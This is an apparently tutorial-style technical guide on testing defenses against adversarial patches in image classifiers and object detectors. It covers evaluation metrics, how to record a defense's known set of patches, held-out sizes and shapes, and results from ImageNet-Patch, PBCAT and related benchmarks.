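# How to test adversarial-patch defenses on patch sizes, shapes and locations they were not built for

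## What a patch attack is and what a defense test measures

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized so that a vision model makes a mistake. Brown, Mané and colleagues named the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which also contains its best-known demonstration. The image classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a tabletop as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers laid a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

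A patch attack changes some of an image's pixels by any amount and leaves most of them alone, whereas earlier attacks on vision models mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. This makes patches practical, since an attacker can print one and stick it to a road sign without touching the camera or the computer behind it. A patch defense is any method meant to keep a model's output correct while a patch is in the image. The model may be a classifier, which gives the whole image one label, or a detector, which draws a labelled box around each object.

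### The mask and the content

Papers on patch attacks write the patched image in nearly the same way:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the patched one and $d$ the content of the patch. The mask $m$ is a grid as wide and high as the image, with 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patched image keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and has the patch pixel where it is 1.

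An 8×8 patch in a 32×32 image covers 64 of 1,024 pixels, so the mask holds 64 ones and the patch has an area fraction of 6.25%. (For detectors, the patch's area is usually compared with that of the box around the object instead.) Sliding the block of ones changes the patch's location. Rearranging the same 64 ones into a 4×16 strip changes its shape, adding ones changes its size, and splitting them into two separate blocks changes the number of patches. All four are properties of $m$. Texture, which includes the patch's colors, patterns and any picture it shows, is a property of $d$. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) also assigns area and location to the mask.

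The distinction between a patch's mask and its content matters because a typical attack optimizes only the content. The attacker first picks a mask, or a simple rule for drawing one, and then runs hundreds or thousands of optimization steps.

Mask and content are not fully independent, though. Each extra 1 in the mask gives the attacker three more color values to choose, so an 8×8 patch has 192 free values and a 16×16 patch has 768. A larger patch therefore hides more of the scene and also gives the optimizer more values to adjust. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the number of free values constant in their size experiment by giving every patch a resolution of 300×300 pixels, whatever its size on the person.

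### What the attacker is after

Brown and colleagues built a universal patch, one piece of content meant to work on any image. They chose the content that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(d,x,l,t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$, and $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants. Averaging over images and placements makes the sticker reusable. It also costs strength: Brown and colleagues note that such a patch has to be much larger than one made for a single image at a single spot.

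An image-specific patch has its content optimized separately for each image. In principle, this attack can never do worse than a universal patch, because the universal patch is always among the options. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) report results for both kinds of patch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their most robust model had an error of 8.8% on clean images and 9.1% under universal patches aimed at one class, so a test with the universal patches alone would have made it look almost immune. Under image-specific patches that could also move to a better location, its error was 45.1%.

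A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose, such as "toaster", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The same patches can have very different success rates under these two definitions. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) tested ready-made targeted patches on classifiers trained to resist small perturbations. These classifiers almost never gave the attacker's label, but they lost about as much accuracy as ordinary classifiers.

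Attacks on object detectors can have two other goals, which *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls hiding and appearing. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, typically a person carrying the patch. An appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. A hiding patch doesn't have to touch the object it hides. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which presents a defense against hiding attacks, distinguishes patches over, close to and far from the object, and cites earlier attacks that worked from far away.

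### Four families of defense, and where geometry gets in

Papers classify patch defenses differently, but most methods fall into four families. Each relies on assumptions about the mask, only some of which are written down as parameters.

Adversarial training mixes patched images into the training data, with patches computed against the model as it learns. Rao and colleagues made half of every batch patched and half clean. The masks drawn during training set each patch's size, shape and location, and *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating more varied training patches, lists as a limitation that such models may resist only patches like those they were trained on. Using larger masks can also reduce robustness. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on square patches whose side was a fixed multiple of the diagonal of the object's box, and doubling the patch size made the detectors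 markedly less robust to several attacks. They instead added faint noise over the whole image to prepare the detector for attacks that cover more of the object.

A second family of defenses finds the patch and erases it before the image reaches the model. Some of these methods flag regions by a property of the texture, such as abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. Others are trained to recognize patches. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark patch pixels, using 55,000 images with 100×100 square patches. A further step expands the marked area into whole squares whose sides come from a fixed list (25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels for the COCO photographs). Both the training patches and this step use squares of set sizes, which is a reason to test other shapes. The team tested circles, triangles and other shapes with the number of pixels held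 fixed, and reports that the defense stayed strong.

Feature clipping works inside the network, on feature vectors (the lists of numbers a network computes for each part of an image). In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed that a universal patch produces unusually long vectors where it sits. Their method shortens any vector longer than a set multiple of the average length in that image. It has no parameter for patch size, but the analysis behind it assumes a patch far smaller than the image. A simple calculation suggests why this matters. Suppose patch vectors are ten times the normal length. If they fill 5% of the positions, the average is 1.45 times the normal length. If they fill 25%, it is 3.25 times, so the larger patch has more than doubled the cap on its own vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that, on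 a person detector, the protection vanished against adaptive attacks (patches optimized against the defended system with full knowledge of the defense) once the patch's side grew to 1.5 times the usual length. Patches optimized on the undefended detector still failed at that size.

Certified defenses come with a proof that, for certain images, no patch from a stated set can change the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of the image in two rounds, using masks chosen so that at least one completely hides any given patch in the set. Its main setting assumes one square patch and a conservative estimate of the patch's size. Other defenses can run without such an estimate, but the proof always needs one, because nobody can certify robustness against an attacker of unknown capability (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022, *ObjectSeeker*).

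The families share the assumption that an image contains only one patch. According to *SpaNN* (2025), which proposes a detector for multiple patches, existing defenses have concentrated on this case, often implicitly.

### Robust accuracy, ASR and AP50

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean test images correctly, and still labels 54 of those 90 correctly once the patch is in place. Its robust accuracy is 54% and its robust error is 46%, which includes the ten images it got wrong without any attack.

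Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which the attack reaches its goal. It means little unless the goal and the denominator are known, because the same run can give several values. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly without the patch. The patch makes it misclassify 36 of those 90, and the other ten images stay wrong. The untargeted ASR is then 40% of the 90 images, or 36% of all 100. If the attack's target is "toaster" and only nine of the 36 are classified that way, the targeted ASR is 10% of the 90.

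Published ASRs for detectors vary even more. Zhang and colleagues counted a success when no "person" box with confidence above 0.5 matched the person wearing their adversarial clothes, and measured an ASR of 96.06% on an undefended detector. Liu and colleagues used photographs of printed patches and counted a success when the detector reported the patch's target object with confidence above 0.3, in a box that overlapped the patch at least loosely. Their ASR on an undefended detector was 7.97%. Both teams used Faster R-CNN detectors, but their patches, goals and thresholds differed, so we can't tell from these ASRs which detector was safer.

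For detectors, the more common score is AP50, which is average precision with a detection counted as correct only if its box overlaps the real object's box by at least 0.5. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an overlap of only one third, and they must share two thirds to reach 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision is calculated by adding boxes from most to least confident and averaging the precision over the recall gained.

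For example, a detector might report four boxes in a photo of four people. Ranked by confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct and the third is wrong, so the detector misses one person. Each person counts for a quarter of the recall. The detector finds the first two people at a precision of 1 and the third at 3/4, and the missed person adds nothing, so AP50 is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 69%. If a hiding patch then removes the second and fourth boxes, the detector finds only one person and AP50 falls to 25%.

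A defense test has to measure whether the model still does its job. For find-and-erase defenses, how accurately they locate the patch is not a reliable substitute. Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of score and found that they disagree. NAPGuard located patches best of the methods they compared, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. With larger patches, the defenses marked the patch more accurately but protected the people less well.

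Certified defenses have their own score, certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on accuracy against any patch in the stated set, whereas robust accuracy covers only the patches that were tested. A traffic-sign classifier in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) had a certified accuracy of 60.0% and labeled 85.7% of images correctly under actual adversarial patches.

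### One mask among thousands

All these scores depend on the masks in the test. Rao and colleagues trained one of their models on small images of German traffic signs, always with an 8×8 square at the same place near the top left corner. When attacked with a square there, the model had a robust error of 3.0%, which is excellent but covers only that one mask.

An 8×8 square patch can occupy 625 positions in a 32×32 image. Across all sizes, there are 11,440 possible square masks and 278,784 upright rectangular ones, and circles and multiple patches add more. Many of these masks are too small to do harm or so large that they cover the sign, and no defense should have to resist those, but plenty of ordinary ones remain. Rao and colleagues kept their patches off the central 10×10 pixels to avoid hiding the sign, which still leaves 336 positions for an 8×8 square.

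The model's robust error rose from 3.0% to 85.6% when the attack could place the square at random among those positions. A defense's known set is every patch size, shape, location, number and texture that it was trained on, tuned on or certified for. This model's known set includes the corner square. The other positions are held-out threats, which are conditions outside the known set that the tester saves for the final test.

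Most of the 82.6-point difference comes from the single corner used in training, since a model trained on randomly placed squares had an error of just 11.3% under the same random attack. Some of the difference also comes from how the attacks were run. Both had 33 attempts per image and kept the worst outcome, but the random attack could try a new location each time while the fixed attack had only one.

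## Recording what the defense has seen and choosing what to hold out

The known set for Rao and colleagues' traffic-sign model has a simple geometry, an 8×8 square near the top left corner. Most defenses are harder to describe because they combine training images, thresholds, size limits and a choice among several trained versions, each of which can carry information about the test patches into the defense. The tester should write down the known set before running any attack, because afterwards it is too easy to call a patch "new" to make the result look better.

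*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of defenses against many kinds of attack, defines a similar record called a knowledge set. It contains every attack that a developer uses to train a model or to choose between models. The developer has full knowledge if the test attacks are exactly those in the set, partial knowledge if the two only overlap, and no knowledge if they share nothing. The paper's example of no knowledge is a developer who prepares for imperceptible noise and then faces a patch. Under this definition, a developer who picks the model that scores best against an attack has knowledge of that attack, even without training on it.

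### What belongs in the record

Segment and Complete, the find-and-erase defense by Liu and colleagues, is a useful example because several of its components contain assumptions. The obvious thing to record is the training data. The team first trained the patch-finding network on 100×100 square patches made by attacking a Faster R-CNN detector, and in a second round used patches optimized against the network itself.

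For each batch of training patches, the record should list the size, shape, location rule and number per image, as well as the model and photographs used to make them. *IPG* notes that a patch depends on the images used to make it and tends to exploit weaknesses particular to one model. A new patch made with the same detector and photographs may therefore be very similar to the training patches.

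The next entry is how far a patch pixel may differ from the original pixel. Liu and colleagues let patch pixels take any value, as a printed sticker can. Other developers train with a tighter bound, which leaves the photograph partly visible through the patch. Their training doesn't include opaque stickers, even if a sticker's outline exactly matches the training patches.

Thresholds and size lists are easier to miss. The patch-finding network marks every pixel to which it gives a patch probability above 0.5. The completion step, which expands the marked area into squares of listed sizes, comes with a guarantee. If $\hat M$ is the marked area, $M$ the true patch and $d_H$ the number of pixels on which they differ, the erased area covers the whole patch whenever

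$$\frac{d_H(\hat M, M)}{|M|}\le\gamma$$

where $|M|$ is the patch's area and $\gamma$ is a tolerance. With $\gamma = 0.2$, for instance, the network could be wrong about 2,000 pixels of a 100×100 patch. But the guarantee only holds if the patch is a square of a listed size. It doesn't cover a disc or a 110×110 square, although the defense may still work on them, because it also erases whatever the network marked.

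So a 75×75 test patch counts as known even though it doesn't appear in the training images, because 75 is on the list. The list also depends on the dataset. It ends at 125 pixels for the COCO photographs and at 100 for xView, a set of overhead images, so a 125-pixel square is known for COCO but held out for xView.

For a certified defense, the record should contain the exact set of patches that the proof covers. Information about the test patch often leaks to the defense through the tester, who sets the assumed patch size to match the test patch. In a real attack, the defender wouldn't know the patch size in advance.

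The last entry covers every attack whose results influenced a decision, such as when to stop training or which version to publish. Public datasets count as well. If a developer retrains a defense on the patch dataset of Zheng and colleagues, all the patches in that dataset's training split become part of the known set.

### Three kinds of novelty

Suppose a developer trains a classifier defense on square patches with sides of 30 and 60 pixels, placed anywhere in the image. Three quite different tests could then be called tests on "unseen patches".

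The mildest test uses a new texture on a 30- or 60-pixel square. A good result shows that the defense doesn't depend on the particular textures it trained on. It supports a claim about other patches of those two sizes, but not about larger ones.

A 45-pixel square is a size the defense has not seen, but it falls within the trained range. If the defense handles it as well as the trained sizes, the developer can reasonably claim protection for squares between 30 and 60 pixels. This test requires leaving a gap in the training sizes, because a defense trained on every size from 30 to 60 pixels has no unseen size in that range to test.

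A 75-pixel square, a long strip or a pair of patches lies outside the range the defense was trained on. Success against these patches is evidence only about the conditions tested, so a defense that withstands a 75-pixel square may still fail against a 90-pixel one.

The record needs a separate range for each property of the training patches. A 10×160 strip has the same area as a 40×40 square, so its area is within the training range, but it is more than twice as long as any training patch. The record also needs to include which combinations of properties occurred. If the large training patches had all been in corners and the small ones everywhere, a large patch in the center would be new, even though its size and location each occur in training.

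An adaptive attack optimizes new patch content for every condition, so a test at 75 pixels changes the texture as well as the size. Running the same attack at 30 and 60 pixels separates the two effects. Any loss at those sizes comes from the new content, and the further loss at 75 pixels comes from the size.

An attack with a new name may also closely resemble one the defense has already seen. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector of adversarial images that trains on one attack and is tested on seven others. Most of the eight are variants of the same gradient method. After training on FGSM, the simplest of them, the detector had a macro-F1 score (an average over classes that balances missed attacks against false alarms) of 99.3% on the gradient-based attacks, but 84.4% on TIPIM, which the paper treats as closer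 to a physical attack. An average over all seven would mostly reflect how similar the attacks are. These attacks are not patches, but testing on ten patches from one optimizer could be misleading in the same way.

### New textures in *The Unseen Adversaries*

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested detectors that label a whole image as clean or patched. They trained a detector on one of the ten ready-made patches in ImageNet-Patch, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for each patch.

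These patches differ in texture but not in size or shape. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes all ten as 50×50 squares, each optimized for a different target class. Ojaswee and Agarwal used the same ten in *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection* and described them as varying in texture and style. The textures are also related, because Pintor and colleagues optimized them all against the same three networks. Kumar and Agarwal's results therefore concern the mildest kind of novelty and can't support a claim about larger patches or other shapes.

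The detector that did best on unseen patches passed image features from a vision transformer to a simple classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Averaged over the ten training patches, its accuracy fell from about 97% on the seen patch to 79.9% on the unseen ones for COCO photographs, and from about 97% to 76.9% for ImageNet photographs.

Accuracy on seen and unseen patches has to be compared within one detector. The highest accuracy on seen patches, 99.3% on COCO, comes from a different detector than the 79.9% figure, one that uses features from the older network VGG16 and a classifier called AdaBoost. Subtracting 79.9 from 99.3 would mix the effect of new patches with the effect of changing detectors.

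Scores on seen patches were also a poor guide to choosing a detector or a training patch. With the SGD classifier on COCO, VGG16 features were one point better than the transformer's on seen patches and almost nine points worse on unseen ones. The transformer detector had its best seen accuracy on COCO (99%) and its worst unseen accuracy (73%) when trained on patch 0. When trained on patch 1, it scored 95% on the seen patch and 86% on the others, its best unseen result.

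Information from the test can also leak in at this step. Kumar and Agarwal report 85% accuracy on unseen patches when they compare their detector with versions that use data augmentation. That is the result for patch 4, which they chose because it did well on unseen patches. A developer without the test results would have no reason to pick patch 4, so the 79.9% average is the fairer estimate.

Ojaswee and Agarwal's earlier benchmark has a smaller leak, because its main tables average over all ten patches, including the one used for training. A VGG16 detector trained on patch 0 has a mean of 80.4%. If it scored 99% on patch 0, its mean on the other nine would be 78.3%.

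Their results also show that the generalization gap means little without the two scores behind it. NASMobileNet's accuracy fell only about 3 points from seen to unseen patches, the smallest drop of any network they tested. But its accuracy on seen patches was at least 17.4 points below that of every other network, so it had less accuracy to lose.

The photographs can be new as well. Ojaswee and Agarwal trained on ImageNet images and then tested on COCO images with the same patches, and one Xception network fell from 81.5% to 74.9%. A tester has to keep the source of the photographs fixed to measure the effect of a new patch.

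### From small patches to clothing: PBCAT

The person-detection tests of PBCAT, Li and colleagues' adversarial training method, are much further from the training data. PBCAT's known set takes some work to write down. During training, each object's box had a 50% chance of receiving a square patch. The method divided the square into 64 cells and kept the half where changing the pixels affected the detector's error most.

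| Property | What PBCAT trained on |
|---|---|
| Shape | Half the cells of an 8×8 grid within a square |
| Size | Side of the square 0.28 times the diagonal of the object's box |
| Location | Random, most often near the center of the box |
| Number | At most one square per object |
| Pixel change | Up to 64/255 in the patch; noise of up to 4/255 everywhere |
| Starting network | ResNet-50, already adversarially trained on ImageNet |
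| Attacks used to compare settings | AdvPatch, AdvTexture and AdvCaT |

In a box twice as high as it is wide, the square covers 20% of the box and the cells that remain cover 10%.

The main test on people uses the same three attacks as the last row. AdvPatch puts a single printable patch on a person. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers it with a pattern that resembles camouflage. For the two clothing attacks, Li and colleagues rendered a 3D person in front of 130 background images. All three attacks were adaptive. Zhang and colleagues showed that attacks with adversarial clothes beat many other defenses.

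The clothing covers most of the person and has no 64/255 limit on pixel changes, so it lies outside the range PBCAT was trained on in size, shape and intensity. The results below are AP50 in percent for a Faster R-CNN detector. AdvOD is an earlier method that trains with whole-image noise and no patches.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
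| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

Without any attack, the full model scored 95.4 on the photographs used for AdvPatch and 92.5 on the rendered scenes. The patch lowered its score by 18 points, and the adversarial clothing lowered it by 29 to 36. Those drops are large, but the undefended detector found almost nobody in adversarial clothes.

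The full model's AdvTexture score is 60.2 in the main comparison and 63.3 in the ablation, where Li and colleagues remove parts of the method one at a time. Its other two scores are identical in both. Differences of about three points in these experiments are therefore weak evidence.

Training on square patches alone gave almost no protection, even against AdvPatch, so a developer who had listed "patches on objects" as known would have been wrong to assume that the defense could handle them. The noise accounted for most of the improvement against AdvPatch, and the selection of cells accounted for most of the improvement against clothing. Adding whole squares to the noise may have weakened the defense against clothing, because AdvOD did better against both kinds of clothing than training on squares and noise together. That comparison is rough, since the AdvOD model was taken ready-made from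 earlier work.

Training on larger patches didn't improve the defense against adversarial clothing. With squares of 16 cells, raising the side from 0.28 to 0.42 times the box diagonal left AP50 almost unchanged against AdvTexture (50.8 and 49.1) and lowered it from 46.2 to 38.5 against AdvCaT. At 0.57 times the diagonal, AP50 fell to 24.6 against AdvTexture and from 78.3 to 63.4 against AdvPatch. Li and colleagues suspect that such large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from it. Because training sizes closer to the test size don't guarantee a better result, recording the training sizes doesn't replace testing the defense.

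#### How much the choice of settings may have helped

PBCAT was never trained on clothing, but its developers saw the clothing results while comparing settings. Li and colleagues report results for different numbers of cells, shares of cells kept and patch sizes, all tested against the same three attacks as the final test. These settings made a large difference, with AP50 against AdvTexture ranging from 19.0 to 60.2.

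The published scores allow a rough estimate of the advantage of seeing the clothing results. A developer who could see only the AdvPatch column would choose 16 cells and a side of 0.42 times the diagonal, which has the best score there, 80.4. That version has an AP50 of 49.1 against AdvTexture and 38.5 against AdvCaT. The version Li and colleagues chose scores 60.2 and 56.4, which is about 11 and 18 points higher. This developer's version would still clearly beat AdvOD on AdvTexture, but it would score slightly lower than AdvOD on AdvCaT.

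So PBCAT's main result supports the claim that this kind of training can produce a detector with considerable resistance to clothing attacks, but it is weaker evidence that a developer who had never tested on such clothing would have built the same detector.

Li and colleagues did not use two further attacks, T-SEA and NatPatch, to compare settings, so the results against them are a cleaner held-out test. AP50 was 90.9 against T-SEA and 86.3 against NatPatch. However, both attacks are much weaker, because Li and colleagues optimized the patches on the undefended detector and applied them unchanged.

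On two other detectors, with somewhat different settings, PBCAT scored 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT on FCOS, but 16.8 and 56.8 on DN-DETR. Resistance to one kind of clothing did not imply resistance to the other, and the kind PBCAT resisted better depended on the detector. A claim about held-out patches should therefore name the detector as well as the defense.

### What benchmarks of unforeseen attacks add

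Researchers who study whole-image attacks met the same problem earlier. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test from six attacks, including artificial fog, snow and elastic warping of the image. They advise developers not to train on any of the six and encourage training on others. Each attack $A$ runs at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, and the score of a model $M$ is

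$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack. ATA is the best accuracy Kang and colleagues reached by training a model on that attack.

Dividing a defense's robust accuracy by that of a model trained on the held-out patch size helps separate weaknesses in the defense from the difficulty of the patch. Suppose a defense has 30% robust accuracy against a large held-out patch. If a model trained on that patch size reaches only 40%, the patch probably hides much of the important image content, and the defense scores a respectable 75. If the trained model reaches 90%, the defense scores 33, and the failure is due to the defense. This method requires training an extra model for each patch condition, which may limit it to a few important conditions.

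Kang and colleagues test at several attack strengths because results at a single strength can mislead. A model they trained on one kind of noise seemed to resist slight elastic warping but had no protection against stronger warping. Similarly, testing a held-out patch shape only at a small size could make a defense look more robust than it is.

They also found that training on a stronger version of a known attack can reduce protection against others. They trained models on noise with a limit on the change to each pixel. Raising that limit from 4 to 32 increased the score against that noise from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average score over the six held-out attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

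In a 2023 revision of the paper under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues turned the advice into a rule that developers may not use the test attacks at all. Of the revised benchmark's 19 attacks, eight determine the score, and developers may tune a defense on the other eleven. PBCAT's evaluation lacked this split. A developer of a patch defense could add it by tuning on one clothing attack and reserving another for the final test.

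The score in the revised benchmark is the mean accuracy over the eight attacks, which can hide very low accuracy against one of them. One ResNet-50 model had a mean accuracy of 13.9%, but its accuracy was 39.7% against an attack on JPEG compression and 0.3% against one that overlays colored polygons.

Dai and colleagues report the worst case as well as the average. They ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each against 16 defended models, and divided each model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the same attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, while the best worst-case score, from a different model, was 3.30. Their leaderboard also lists the share of test attacks that each defense had seen, which was 8.84% for the model with the best average. Papers on patch defenses could easily report this share too.

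A third measure in *MultiRobustBench* tracks how sharply accuracy changes between a known attack and one of nearly the same difficulty. For patches, this means testing just outside the known set as well as far beyond it. If a defense trained on squares of up to 60 pixels loses 30 points of accuracy on 64-pixel squares, it has probably learned the size limit itself.

Neither benchmark scores defenses against patches, which differ from separate attacks like fog and elastic warping in that one patch condition can contain another. An attacker with a 60×60 patch can imitate any 50×50 patch inside it by filling the border with the original pixels, so tuning a defense on the larger patch may also prepare it for the smaller one. A tester who wants the final conditions to be independent of the tuning conditions should separate them by more than a few pixels, or hold out a different property, such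 as shape or number of patches.

The record also needs a date, because the known set grows. When a developer changes a defense because it failed against a reserved patch, that patch becomes part of the known set, and the next version of the defense needs a new final test.

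## Using ready-made patch datasets

Making patches for a test takes time because each test condition needs its own optimization, and poor settings can produce weak patches that make a defense look better than it is. Ready-made datasets save this work by supplying transfer patches, which their makers optimized on other models and which a tester applies unchanged to the model under test. But the makers also chose the patch sizes, shapes and locations, and these may all be ones the defense was built for.

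### Inside ImageNet-Patch

ImageNet-Patch (2022) is a dataset for classifiers. Pintor and colleagues chose ten target classes, including "banana", "sock" and "typewriter keyboard", and optimized one patch for each. They wanted patches that would also fool networks they hadn't used, so they optimized on three at once: AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. For a target class $y_t$, they looked for the patch content $d$ that solves

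$$\min_d\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\mathcal{L}\left(x_j\oplus A d,\ y_t;\ \theta_m\right)\right]$$

Each $x_j$ is one of 20 photographs and each $\theta_m$ is one of the three networks. $A$ is a random rotation and shift, $\oplus$ pastes the patch into the photograph, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network gives the target class a high probability.

The optimization starts from random noise and goes through the 20 photographs 5,000 times. It keeps drawing new rotations of up to π/8 (22.5 degrees) either way and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the image center along each axis. The patch is always a 50×50 square in a 224×224 image, or 5% of the area. Pintor and colleagues then pasted each of the ten finished patches into the same 5,000 test photographs, again with random rotations and shifts, which gave 50,000 images.

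The dataset therefore varies the patch's location, rotation and target class, and the texture changes with the target class. The size, shape and number of patches stay fixed. The locations cover only part of the image. An unrotated 50×50 square fits into a 224×224 image in 30,625 positions, and the allowed shifts reach 18,769 of them, or 61%. The square never comes within 19 pixels of the edge, because Pintor and colleagues wanted to avoid patches too close to the border. Tests on this dataset would therefore miss a defense's failures if they occur only in the corners.

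The ten patches were optimized without changes of scale, so a patch that is enlarged or shrunk to test another size may fail because it is a weaker attack rather than because the defense works.

### Targeted success and lost accuracy

Pintor and colleagues tested 127 networks and reported 15 in detail. The table shows ten of these, with all values in percent. The share kept is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correct answers that stay correct when the patch is applied. Names in parentheses are the network's developers.

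| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share kept | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used in the optimization) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 16 | 61.0 |
| ResNet18 (used in the optimization) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 41 | 43.1 |
| AlexNet (used in the optimization) | 56.2 | 11.3 | 20 | 25.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 67 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 73 | 1.7 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 62.5 | 49.5 | 79 | 0.5 |
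| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Salman) | 64.1 | 48.6 | 76 | 0.3 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Wong) | 53.5 | 38.5 | 72 | 0.3 |
| Network trained on extra data (Mahajan) | 73.5 | 50.7 | 69 | 10.4 |
| Network trained on extra data (Yalniz) | 83.8 | 77.4 | 92 | 0.8 |

The patches cut the accuracy of the three adversarially trained networks by 13 to 16 points, although these networks look immune if you read only the last column. The patches hardly even raised the target label's rank. The target was among the Engstrom network's ten most likely labels for 5.1% of images, compared with 48.2% for GoogLeNet.

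Networks with nearly equal targeted success rates can also differ widely in robust accuracy. One network built to resist common image corruptions had a targeted success rate of 9.3% and a robust accuracy of 19.1%, while GoogLeNet had 9.0% and 46.9%. The first network's lower clean accuracy (56.6%) explains less than half of the difference in robust accuracy. Across all 127 networks, the correlation between robust accuracy and targeted success was only −0.44. A patch defense has to preserve the correct label, so robust accuracy should be the main score.

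Any opaque square can lower robust accuracy by hiding the object, so Pintor and colleagues repeated the test with random, unoptimized patches. With these, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy was 0.99 in the revised version of their paper, compared with 0.85 for the optimized patches. So some networks resist optimized patches better than others with the same clean accuracy, and covering part of the picture doesn't account for that difference.

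However, a correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy networks lose because a patch covers part of the image. The correlation would be 1 even if a patch halved every network's accuracy. A tester should therefore report accuracy with a random patch of the same size and shape next to the other two scores. If a defended network scores 62% on clean images, 57% with random patches and 50% with optimized ones, about five of the twelve lost points come from covering part of the image.

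The ranking of the 15 networks also depends on the score, although the same three lead by both robust accuracy and the share of clean accuracy kept. MobileNet is fourth by robust accuracy but sixth by share kept, while the Engstrom network rises from a tie for sixth to fourth and the Mahajan network drops from fifth to ninth. Robust accuracy is the better guide for choosing a network, since a network can keep a large share of a poor clean accuracy. To find out what a defense contributes, a tester has to run the same network with and without it.

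### What later tests of the ten patches found

The patches have little effect on some newer networks. In 2026, Kumar and Agarwal applied them to ten classifiers, including two transformers. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-Tiny. A defense for either network could recover only two or three points on this test, too little to distinguish a good defense from a mediocre one. The patches were optimized on three older convolutional networks, so these results aren't strong evidence that transformers resist patches. Patches optimized on a transformer may do much more harm.

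Kumar and Agarwal also added noise to the patched images. ViT-B/16's accuracy then fell to between 63% and 68%, depending on the noise, but they list no accuracy for noise without a patch, so the extra loss may come mostly from the noise. Targeted success is more useful here because noise alone would rarely make a network classify an image as a soap dispenser. With noise, targeted success rose from 46% to about 78% on ResNet-18 and from 0.7% to between 4% and 6% on ViT-B/16. Noise seems to help these patches, although the effect on ViT-B/16 was small.

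For their revised paper, Pintor and colleagues printed the patches and took 90 photographs of them on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon. They describe the printed patches as less effective than the digital ones, and targeted success did fall on the networks used in the optimization, for example from 61.0% to 34.4% on SqueezeNet. But MobileNet lost 44 points of accuracy in the photographs, compared with 20 in the digital test. One possible reason is that a sticker covers much of a lemon. The photographs confirm that printed patches can work, but three objects are too few to estimate reliably how often.

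Pintor and colleagues say their dataset gives an approximate, preliminary evaluation and that attacking the model directly would be more accurate. They also note that it covers only ten target classes and, in the revised version of the paper, that all the patches come from one attack method.

### What the detector datasets vary

Four datasets for object detectors offer more variety. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains photographs of printed patches in public places, each patch designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called GAP along with a patch detector. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues) provides photographs of real traffic signs with instructions for rendering a patch on each sign, but testers supply the patch. Zheng and colleagues published the newest of the four,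 APDE, in 2025.

| Dataset | Contents | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Patch | 10 patches, 50,000 images | Location, rotation, target class | 50×50 square, one per image |
| APRICOT | 60 patches, 1,011 photographs | Circle or square, target class, distance, angle, location, lighting | Printed width of 10 inches, one per photograph |
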